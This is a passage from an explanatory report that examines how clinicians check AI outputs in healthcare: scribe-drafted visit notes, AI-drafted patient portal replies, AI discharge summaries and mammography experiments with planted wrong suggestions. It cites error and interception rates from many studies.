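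The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered the cursor over the key image behind a flag. The quarter of radiologists who did this least did it for 8% of flags, and the quarter who did it most did it for 45%. Both groups rejected 19% of flags, while a group in between rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hovered least bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who hovered most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. Hovering is only a rough sign of checking, because a radiologist can inspect the same clot on the scan itself. Even so, the results suggest that radiologists who reject the same share of AI findings can review them in very different ways.

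A small group of patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, which gives a little evidence on whether the rejections were right. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. These figures aren't error rates, because a clot can form or dissolve within a month and doctors repeat the scan mainly for patients who still worry them.

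## AI-drafted visit notes: from heavy rewriting to signing unchanged

Ambient AI scribes leave a fuller record of the clinician's review than most radiology tools do, because a hospital can compare the draft with the signed note word by word. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from a two-month pilot in 2024, in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used the same scribe. On average, one physician changed 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%.

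A physician who signs AI-drafted visit notes unchanged may not be reading them, or the drafts may be good. To tell which, a hospital would have to know how often the drafts are wrong and why physicians edit them.

### How errors get into a draft

The language model works from a transcript, so a misheard word can end up in a fluent sentence. The Dutch clinic in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* found that its scribe had turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Wrong numbers are harder to spot. *For the record* describes a test on orthodontic dictation in which one system changed the instructed time for wearing a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Speech software also often drops or mishears sounds such as "mm-hm", which may be a patient's only answer to a question.

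The language model can add things that nobody said or decided. One draft in the Davis pilot contained advice on substance abuse that the clinician hadn't given, an error that did little harm. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan. The model can also leave things out. A third draft left out the weight loss, fatigue and change of medication that the patient had talked about.

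Other errors come from recording true information about someone else as the patient's. A Davis draft listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. Clinicians at another Californian hospital described a draft that did the same with a spouse's organ transplant, and one that included someone else's chemotherapy order because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. Drafts can also include statements the speaker has taken back. In one of the test consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, and two of the three products recorded it as care the patient had received.

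### How many drafts contain an error

Estimates vary enormously depending on who counts the errors and how. The Davis physicians graded some of their own drafts. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare drafts with transcripts sentence by sentence. Fox and colleagues used AI models to find and verify errors, and had two clinicians check samples of the results.

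| Study | Drafts | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 from real outpatient visits, one product, 2024 | Omissions in 18% of drafts, inventions in 11.5%, misused or misattributed statements in 9.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 from 25 mock UK primary care consultations, 18 experimental set-ups | 1.47% of note sentences invented, 3.45% of transcript sentences wrongly left out |
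| Fox and colleagues | 565 from recorded and scripted consultations, three commercial products, 2026 | At least one verified error in 31.3% of drafts |

Even a low error rate per sentence can produce frequent errors per note. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences, and the doctors found 191 invented sentences in 450 notes. They classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That is almost one for every five notes. The doctors also found 286 major omissions, or nearly two for every three notes.

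Those averages include some set-ups that worked badly. With one set of instructions to the model, 25 notes contained one major invention and ten major omissions. When the researchers had the model break the transcript into separate facts before writing, the notes for the same 25 consultations contained 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions. A vendor can change such instructions without the clinician seeing any difference on the screen.

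The Davis physicians judged that 19 of their 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. They usually graded a draft on the day of the visit, a median of 3.9 hours afterwards, and relied on their own knowledge of the visit rather than systematically comparing the draft with the transcript. An omission that the physician had also forgotten would therefore not be counted.

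Fox and colleagues tested how much their own figure depended on how strictly errors were judged. They had the same AI reviewer judge the suspected errors in a fifth of the notes twice, once with strict instructions and once with lenient ones. It upheld 9.3% of the suspected errors under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones, which raised the share of sampled notes containing an error from 28% to 97%. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which some hospitals' systems would supply. Excluding the invented names and dates that a record might have prevented lowers the main figure from 31.3% to 24.8%.

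Physicians' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which reviewers marked invented content in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Judging the AI scribe, or the clinician reviewing its drafts, against a flawless note would be unfair.

### What the Davis pilot measured

The vendor counted the words a physician added, deleted or replaced and divided the total by the number of words in the final note. By this measure, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note, and the middle half of notes ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%. Physicians left 143 of the 960 measured notes (14.9%) unedited.

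The 960 measured notes are only 12.7% of the 7,545 that the pilot produced. Technical problems prevented the vendor from supplying the rest, and nobody knows whether they were similar. Family and internal medicine account for 97% of the measured notes. The physicians were volunteers. Some produced very few notes (the minimum was ten), so the most extreme personal averages may rest on little data. A wide range is still plausible. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed comments from 279 physicians using several products. Some said the drafts needed minimal editing, and others described extensive editing as a burden.

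| Specialty | Measured notes | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 364 | 9.5% |
| Paediatrics | 4 | 22.4% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 21 | 34.4% |

Four paediatric notes are too few to show much about how paediatricians edit drafts. The 21 ear, nose and throat notes came from at most three physicians, so one person's habits could account for much of that figure. Those physicians also graded 26 drafts for errors and gave all of them full marks. They seem to have rewritten about a third of the text in drafts they considered free of problems, though the study didn't match the graded drafts to the measured ones.

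The same pattern holds across the pilot. Physicians gave full marks to 68% of the drafts they graded but left only 15% of the measured drafts unedited. If the two samples are comparable, physicians found problems in at most 32% of drafts but edited 85%, so they edited at least 53% of all drafts without having found anything wrong with them.

The 143 unedited notes are just as hard to interpret, because nobody checked them against the visits. If serious errors were as common in them as in the graded drafts, seven or eight notes with a serious error went into patients' records. The true number is probably lower, since physicians are more likely to leave a good draft alone, and it could be zero.

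The formula also distorts the result. If a physician cuts 100 words of padding from a 300-word draft, the vendor's measure is 100 edits divided by 200 remaining words, or 50%, although the physician changed only a third of the draft and corrected nothing. Restoring a missing "null" to "null demyelination", the error in the Healthwatch case described earlier, would change about 0.3% of a 300-word note but could spare the patient a frightening false diagnosis.

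The percentage can't distinguish substantive review from nominal review. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking heavily edited and unedited notes over time to detect changes in physicians' vigilance. This is more promising than comparing physicians with each other, but a fall in editing could still mean that the software had improved.

### What clinicians change, and why

Three studies from the University of California, Irvine give a better idea of how clinicians edit the drafts. The largest, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compared 71,173 sections of drafts with the final versions. Everyday medical terms became 28% less frequent and professional terms 29% less frequent, which suggests that clinicians were mostly shortening the text. Only about 1.2% of the everyday terms they deleted were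 confirmed to have been replaced with professional ones.

Cho and colleagues also used a program to sort 207 clinicians by how much they changed these terms. It grouped them into 175 moderate editors, 28 heavy editors and four whose sections showed no change at all. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, so the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The four still stand out, because clinicians in the other groups who left sections unchanged did so only some of the time. Editing didn't differ significantly between specialty groups, which is another reason to be cautious about the high figure for ear, nose and throat at Davis.

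Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians. They divided the changes into 713 passages, many of which fitted more than one category. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 7.2% involved changes between lay and technical wording, and 4.5% involved changes to abbreviations.

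The categories record what an edited passage is about, not whether the draft was wrong. Changing "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg" corrects the dose of an epilepsy drug. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds detail to a statement that may already have been true. Both count as edits to clinical content, and so would deleting a long-winded sentence about a blood test. This is how edits to clinical content can dominate one study while edits for length dominate the other. Guo and colleagues had no audio and didn't check whether either version was correct, so the share of edits that fixed an error is unknown.

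The third study, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is based on interviews with 30 clinicians, half of them in primary care. Seventeen mentioned correcting errors to keep the record accurate. More mentioned other reasons: 25 edited to add the precision their specialty needed, 25 to meet billing, legal or evidentiary standards, and 26 to make the note more professional and quicker to read. These figures count clinicians, not edits, and some clinicians may not have mentioned correcting errors because they take it for granted.

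Specialists often found drafts accurate but not good enough. One complained that a draft "sounded like an internal medicine doctor". Rheumatologists had to add whether disease activity was low, moderate or high. A clinician in psychiatry called the drafted assessments "severely lacking" because they missed what patients only implied.

Clinicians also add details to the draft for billing and insurance. A neurosurgeon explained that an insurer may refuse to pay for an operation unless the note shows a certain number of weeks of physical therapy beforehand. Clinicians who bill by time add the options they discussed and rejected, because discussing them took time. In oncology, billing rules require more detail about consent than a doctor would naturally say aloud to a patient. A clinician may put a lot of work into these additions without checking the rest of the note for errors.

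Legal caution often overlaps with accuracy. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case the patient did have lupus. Others said the scribe turned their "possibly" into a definite statement. Restoring the doubt protects the clinician and also corrects the record, which might otherwise lead the next doctor to treat a guess as an established diagnosis. A word count or a list of topics can't show whether an edit was made for legal protection or for accuracy.

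Guo and colleagues report that clinicians put more effort into editing when their notes required more complex reasoning and faced closer billing and legal scrutiny. Some reduced their editing by using the scribe only for sections they trusted. The incentive to edit is therefore strongest where an insurer or a lawyer might read the note, which is not necessarily where an error would harm the patient most.

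### Errors left in signed notes

To find out what review misses, researchers have to compare the signed note with what people said. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) did this for 217 notes from two American health systems. The notes date from 2016, before ambient AI scribes. Physicians dictated them, speech-recognition software typed them, professional transcriptionists corrected them, and the physicians then reviewed and signed them.

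The researchers made their own transcript of each dictation, replaying the audio at different speeds and consulting the patient's record where a word was unclear. Two physicians then decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how a reader understood the note and so affect care, billing or a lawsuit.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
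|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician's review and signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

*For the record* cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as the effect of "human review", in a passage about clinicians checking AI-drafted notes. The figures are correct, but transcriptionists made most of the improvement. They reduced the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41 (91%), and physicians then reduced it to 21 (a further 49% of those remaining). These are net reductions, because an editor can also introduce errors.

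A transcriptionist's whole task is to make the text match the dictation, while a physician fits the checking in among other duties and, in this study, often did it late. Physicians signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, and one note after 146 days.

Some of the errors physicians missed were easy to spot. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still had such a blank, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. This is good evidence of nominal review, at least of those sentences, but 7.4% isn't a miss rate, which would require knowing how many blanks physicians did fill in.

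Other errors were very hard to notice. One physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist didn't restore it, and the physician signed an instruction to take the drug every four hours regardless of pain.

The 49% can't be applied directly to ambient AI scribes. The physicians were looking for errors that a professional had already missed, which were probably harder than average to spot. They might have caught a larger share in the software's raw draft, since many of its errors were obvious nonsense, such as a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. But they had composed the notes themselves while dictating, whereas with an ambient AI scribe, the language model selects what to include and the clinician has to notice what it left out.

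*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a Melbourne study, makes a similar comparison with an ambient AI scribe, using material collected over 28 days in June and July 2025. Even this design has a gap, because the transcripts came from the same software as the drafts. If the software transcribes a dose incorrectly, the transcript and the note will contain the same wrong dose.

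The signed note may also differ from the recording for good reasons. A clinician who adds an examination finding that nobody said aloud improves the note, but an auditor who has only the recording could think the finding was made up.

### A fragile safeguard

Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that hospitals trust the clinician's review too much. Clinicians often have to check a mostly accurate draft from memory. The hospital probably bought the AI scribe to save time, so slow checking looks like a failure to use it properly. Making clinicians responsible for the note doesn't change either of these conditions.

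The article is a viewpoint and doesn't measure how often review fails. Preston and colleagues accept that review may work in many cases, but say that this doesn't make it dependable. The dictation study is compatible with this view, even though its two stages of review together removed more than 95% of the clinically significant errors. Transcriptionists removed most of them, and they had the audio and a job devoted to checking, which Preston and colleagues say a busy clinician often lacks. When physicians reviewed the notes under ordinary working conditions, they missed about half of the remaining errors.

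There is direct but weak evidence that clinicians miss errors when reading AI notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study of 385 consultations in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4%. The clinicians may have overlooked most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged many that didn't matter. Fox and colleagues' own experiment with strict and lenient instructions makes either explanation credible.

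The Davis physicians did better when they answered specific questions. Their grading form had separate questions about omissions, inventions, misused statements and bias, and they reported a problem in about a third of the drafts. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, not including the time to read the note. The pilot had no comparison group without the form, so it can't show how many of those problems the same physicians would have caught in an ordinary review before signing.

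## AI-drafted messages and discharge documents sent to patients

Many hospitals let patients write to their clinic through a portal, a secure website or app connected to their medical record. A language model can draft the reply, which a clinician then edits and sends. More than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A visit note usually goes to another clinician, who may notice an error, but a patient reading a portal reply may not, because they wrote to ask something they didn't know.

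A reply is in one way easier to check than a visit note, because the patient's message is on the same screen as the draft and the clinician doesn't have to rely on memory. But patients often leave out something the clinician needs to know, and then the right reply is a question. Some rules depend on clinicians checking well. For example, California's requirement to tell patients that AI wrote a message doesn't apply if a clinician has reviewed it, as a later section explains.

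### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI-generated replies to edit and "send". Four of the replies contained a planted error.

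One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine. Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. Ketoacidosis often causes vomiting, as stomach viruses do, but it can kill without prompt treatment.

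Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the missed ketoacidosis. According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, so 25% to 35% intercepted any given error. One physician corrected all four errors.

Depending on the draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty message unedited. Since 13 to 15 let the error through, between four and eight must have edited the message without correcting the error. A hospital that treated every edited message as reviewed would have counted those messages as successful reviews.

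Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted them. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a patient a message containing an error. They may have meant that the drafts were safe as long as a doctor checked them, but in this exercise that check failed about two-thirds of the time.

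The physicians missed the typo about as often as the ketoacidosis, which is odd. A doctor could read the draft carefully and still fail to recognise ketoacidosis, but anyone who reads the sentence should see a misspelt medicine name. Perhaps many of the physicians were skimming, or some saw the typo and thought the patient would understand it anyway. With only 20 participants, the study could also easily have missed a real difference in how often they caught each error.

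Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, vigilance could be worse in a clinic where faulty drafts are rarer than four in 18. But doctors in a clinic may know the patient and are responsible for what happens to them, which could make them check more carefully. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies.

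An earlier study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, compared the same doctors with and without drafts. Six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 fictitious cancer patients without AI, and later edited replies drafted by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The edited replies were closer in length and content to the AI drafts than to the doctors' own replies. The drafts may have primed the doctors, or the doctors may have thought the extra explanations were worth keeping.

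That study also found that these systems sometimes fail to convey urgency even when researchers haven't planted that error. The oncologists judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's drafts could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, usually because the draft didn't tell the patient to seek care immediately. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

### Clinicians often ignore the draft

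The physicians in Biro's study had to deal with every draft. In a real inbox, clinicians can ignore the draft and write a reply from scratch, and they usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used 12% of drafts in one live pilot and 17.5% in another, rising to 35.8% after nurses joined. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 clinicians and support staff in New York used drafts 19.4% of the time.

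Clinicians differ widely in how often they use the drafts. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, a 2024 study of 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology, found a mean rate of use of 20%. The four primary care nurses averaged 11% and the eight clinical pharmacists in the same clinics averaged 44%, though both groups were small. The standard deviation across all clinicians, a measure of how far individuals lie from the mean, was 27 percentage points. Because no rate can fall below zero, a standard deviation this much larger than the mean implies that many people used almost no drafts and a few used a lot.

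When a clinician discards a draft, any errors in it don't reach the patient, even if the clinician never noticed them. Low use of drafts therefore limits the harm from poor checking. Clinicians probably discard the obviously bad drafts, so the errors in the ones they use may be fewer but harder to spot.

Clinicians in live pilots also seem to edit more than the physicians in Biro's simulation. In the pilot where clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, that is about one in seven of the drafts they used. The physicians in the simulation sent 35% to 45% of faulty drafts unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that drafts in live pilots almost always needed editing.

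The most detailed comparison between departments comes from a Dutch university hospital. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties for 16 weeks in 2024. All the clinicians used the same software with the same instructions to the model and had completed the same compulsory online training. They could not send a draft directly, because the software first made them choose between opening the draft and opening a blank reply.

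| Department | Replies | Started from the draft | Of those, kept a substantial part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 27 | 100% | 41% |
| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 63% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 95 | 93% | 43% |
| Gynaecology | 108 | 69% | 27% |
| Nephrology (kidney disease) | 68 | 44% | 67% |
| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 53% |

The threshold for "substantial" was low, at a 10% match between the words of the draft and the final message. Most replies that began as drafts still fell below it. Clinicians opened the draft for 58% of the 919 replies, but only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, reached the threshold.

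Counting how often a team opens AI drafts can mislead about how critically it reviews them. Orthopaedic clinicians opened the draft every time, yet they rewrote nearly everything in more than half of those replies. Oncology clinicians opened few drafts but kept a substantial part of about half of those. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that the drafts suited some specialties' questions better than others, but they didn't ask the clinicians. The departments had the same software and training, so the remaining explanations are the messages themselves and each department's working habits, and the study can't separate the two.

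One reply shows how much medical content a clinician may change. A patient had asked about sending a stool sample after norovirus, a stomach infection. The draft advised waiting until three weeks had passed, because the virus can remain in the stool for that long. The clinician advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the test result was high.

The paper treats the high adoption rate as a sign of safe use. But the researchers didn't check any of the sent messages for mistakes, so the study can't show how many errors the clinicians caught.

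The drafts did not save time either. Replies that kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds in total, compared with 157 for replies written from scratch. Clinicians spent less time writing but more time reading before they began. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a similar trade-off in the New York study, where reading a draft added an estimated 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The software there drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply, so those drafts were either read without being used or not read at all.

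### How much editing the drafts would need

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to use past conversations to estimate how much clinicians would edit AI drafts. They collected 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians at Dartmouth Health, a largely rural American health system. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the portal as using AI to draft replies, but clinicians had written the replies in these exchanges themselves. The researchers generated AI drafts afterwards and compared them with the clinicians' replies.

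The researchers used nearly all the 146,000 exchanges to train models. Their tests used sets of 100 to 300 messages, and they tested the leading commercial models only on the set of 100, which was partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy.

A program scores each draft by checking whether it contains the content of each sentence in the clinician's reply. Missing content counts as something the clinician would have to add, and extra content as something to delete. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested, had a recall of 43% and a precision of 20%. Its combined score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

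That percentage does not measure the time saved compared with writing from scratch. Suppose the clinician's reply would be 100 words long. At 43% recall, the draft contains 43 of those words. If they make up only 20% of the draft, the draft is 215 words long, so the clinician has to delete 172 words and write 57. Those 229 words of changes are about 27% fewer than if the clinician deleted the whole draft and wrote all 100 words. Compared with starting from a blank page, the draft saves writing 43 words but requires deleting 172, so it reduces the work only if deleting a word takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one.

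Deleting text is quick, so the draft may well pass that test. Deciding what to delete takes longer, because the clinician has to read all 215 words to do it properly. Tim Burdick, a family physician who co-wrote the paper, guesses that a draft would help much only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. Nobody in the study timed a clinician, and the models date from 2025.

A low score doesn't mean that a draft was wrong, either. For 40 messages, Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians each write a reply, then tested how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another. The score was 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini's. Clinicians would apparently edit a competent colleague's reply as heavily as the AI's. This is another reason not to treat edits as a count of errors, as with the visit notes discussed earlier.

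The comparison showed more about what AI drafts leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Drafts from models without special instructions or training included questions about symptoms in 2% of replies and about medication in 5%. These drafts contained a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft included a suggestion that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

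To notice an omission like this, the clinician has to think about the woman's symptoms as if the draft weren't there. Clinicians in Biro's simulation needed to do the same with the ketoacidosis and blood clot drafts.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

Discharge documents record what happened in hospital and what to do at home, for both the family and the child's next doctor. Hospitals have started using AI to draft these too. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS trust in London, has a tool that drafts discharge letters from the medical record.

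*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial, released in October 2026, that tracked individual errors from AI drafts to final documents. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to have their documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

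Families didn't understand the AI-assisted documents any better, which was the main question. The difference in understanding was −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%). The drafts contained 22 claims with no basis in the child's record, and clinicians removed 18 of them. The model also expanded 22 abbreviations incorrectly, of which clinicians corrected only six.

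| Type of error | In the drafts | Intercepted | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but chance can't easily explain such a wide gap. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for expansions. These intervals treat each error as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if one careless doctor signed several of the wrong expansions.

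Raters judged none of the discrepancies left in the 117 final records for physicians to be serious. This is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, serious errors could occur in as many as one record in 20 without appearing in the trial. The rating also applied to records that physicians read, and a parent is less able than a physician to recognise that an expanded term is wrong.

### Why a wrong expansion is hard to notice

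The trial didn't test why clinicians treated the two types of error so differently, but the steps of review suggest some reasons. Suppose a doctor treats a child's eye infection and writes "drops OD" in the record. OD means the right eye in eye care, but once a day in British prescriptions. One draft lists a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned, and another gives instructions to use the drops once a day.

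The allergy is a new subject. The doctor saw the child recently, doesn't remember any talk of allergies, and finds nothing about them in the record. Either the memory or the record is enough to raise doubt, even at a glance.

"Once a day" doesn't raise the same doubt as the allergy, because the child did get drops, drops have a schedule, and the record contains an entry at that point. A doctor who checks the record sees "OD" and may feel that it confirms the draft. To notice the error, the doctor has to ask which meaning the writer intended, and if a colleague wrote the entry, the doctor's own memory may not help. The doctor has consulted the source in both cases, so the review counts as substantive, but only the allergy is likely to be removed.

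How clinicians correct errors may also matter. They often shorten AI drafts, and can delete an unsupported addition along with the padding without recognising that it was false. A wrong expansion sits inside a sentence the clinician wants to keep, so cutting for length won't remove it. The 82% may therefore overstate how many additions the clinicians noticed.

Abbreviations caused misunderstandings between clinicians well before AI began to expand them. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* (2025) studied software that prompted junior doctors at a Sydney hospital to replace abbreviations in their letters. Because the prompt reaches the doctor who knows what the abbreviation means, the meaning doesn't have to be inferred by a model later.

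### What a single interception rate conceals

The clinicians in the trial intercepted 24 of 44 errors, or 55%. The rate for each type of error was far from 55%, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix. Out of 100 errors, the same clinicians, checking in the same way, would have intercepted about 76 if 90 had been additions, but about 33 if 90 had been wrong expansions.

A hospital's interception rate could thus fall after a software update even if review got no worse. If the update removed most of the inventions, fewer errors would reach patients, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be wrong expansions. Two departments' rates could differ for the same reason if only one works from notes full of shorthand.

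The trial's two categories also leave out omissions, a common type of error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 adult emergency visits. It found invented information in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, though most of the errors had little potential for harm. An interception rate based on additions and expansions can't show whether clinicians would have restored the missing information.

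Editing can even remove information. In a South Korean study summarised by JUCM, six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases with and without AI help. Reviewers rated the physician-edited notes 4.23 out of 5 for completeness on average, compared with 4.34 for the unedited AI drafts and 4.03 for notes written without AI. The loss is small and may consist of unneeded details.

### Comparing the simulation with the trial

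The physicians in Biro's study let through about two-thirds of the errors, including two that could have delayed emergency treatment. The emergency department clinicians let through a little under half, and none of the errors they left in the records was serious. These results don't show that doctors check better when the patients are real.

| | Portal simulation | Emergency department trial |
|---|---|---|
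| Patients | Fictitious | Real children |
| Errors | Planted in four of 18 drafts | 44 errors of two types that the model made in 58 drafts |
| Severity | Two of the four could delay urgent care | No discrepancy rated serious in the final records |
| Interception rate | 25% to 35% for each error | 82% for additions, 27% for wrong expansions |

Planting errors lets researchers test dangerous mistakes that may be too rare to appear in 58 documents. Biro and colleagues planted an error involving a child's ketoacidosis, so they could measure how often doctors missed it. But their average depends on which errors they chose to plant, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors get through in ordinary care.

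The trial has the opposite weakness. Its errors came from the model itself, in the proportions clinicians there would see, but its result on serious errors is ambiguous. The drafts may never have contained any, or clinicians may have removed them all. The trial would be evidence that review stops dangerous mistakes only in the second case.

The clinicians also had different things to check against. Those in the emergency department had a record of the visit, so additions it didn't support stood out. Biro's physicians had a message from a patient they didn't know, and the two most dangerous drafts were wrong because they left out conclusions that should have been drawn from it. The word "ketoacidosis" would not have appeared in the message, so the physicians had to reach that diagnosis themselves, with a plausible answer about stomach viruses already on the screen.

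## Experiments that give doctors wrong AI advice

Other researchers have studied diagnosis by planting errors, as Biro and colleagues did in their portal drafts. They give doctors a set of cases with AI advice, some of it wrong, and compare the doctors' accuracy with accuracy in a control condition. They usually make the advice wrong on purpose, but a few experiments use mistakes the AI made itself.

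The measured effect of wrong advice depends on the comparison. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly on their own, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Accuracy with wrong advice is then 40 percentage points lower than with correct advice, but 20 points lower than with no advice. Only the second difference measures the harm from wrong advice, and two of the best-known experiments can be used to calculate only the first.

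### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, from a standard system for classifying breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

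| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, but they chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion.

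Even when the AI suggested the right category, the radiologists chose a different one for about one mammogram in five, so they weren't just copying its suggestions. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested a category that was too high. That error can lead to extra tests for a healthy woman, while a category that is too low can delay a cancer diagnosis.

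According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. The fall from about 80% to 20% therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2026 experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye-tracking showed the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which may explain the lower sensitivity.

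The breast radiologists at Urbanside may have been less exposed to this effect, because they read each image before opening the AI result. A reader who sees the prompts from the start may never look closely at the unmarked tissue.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

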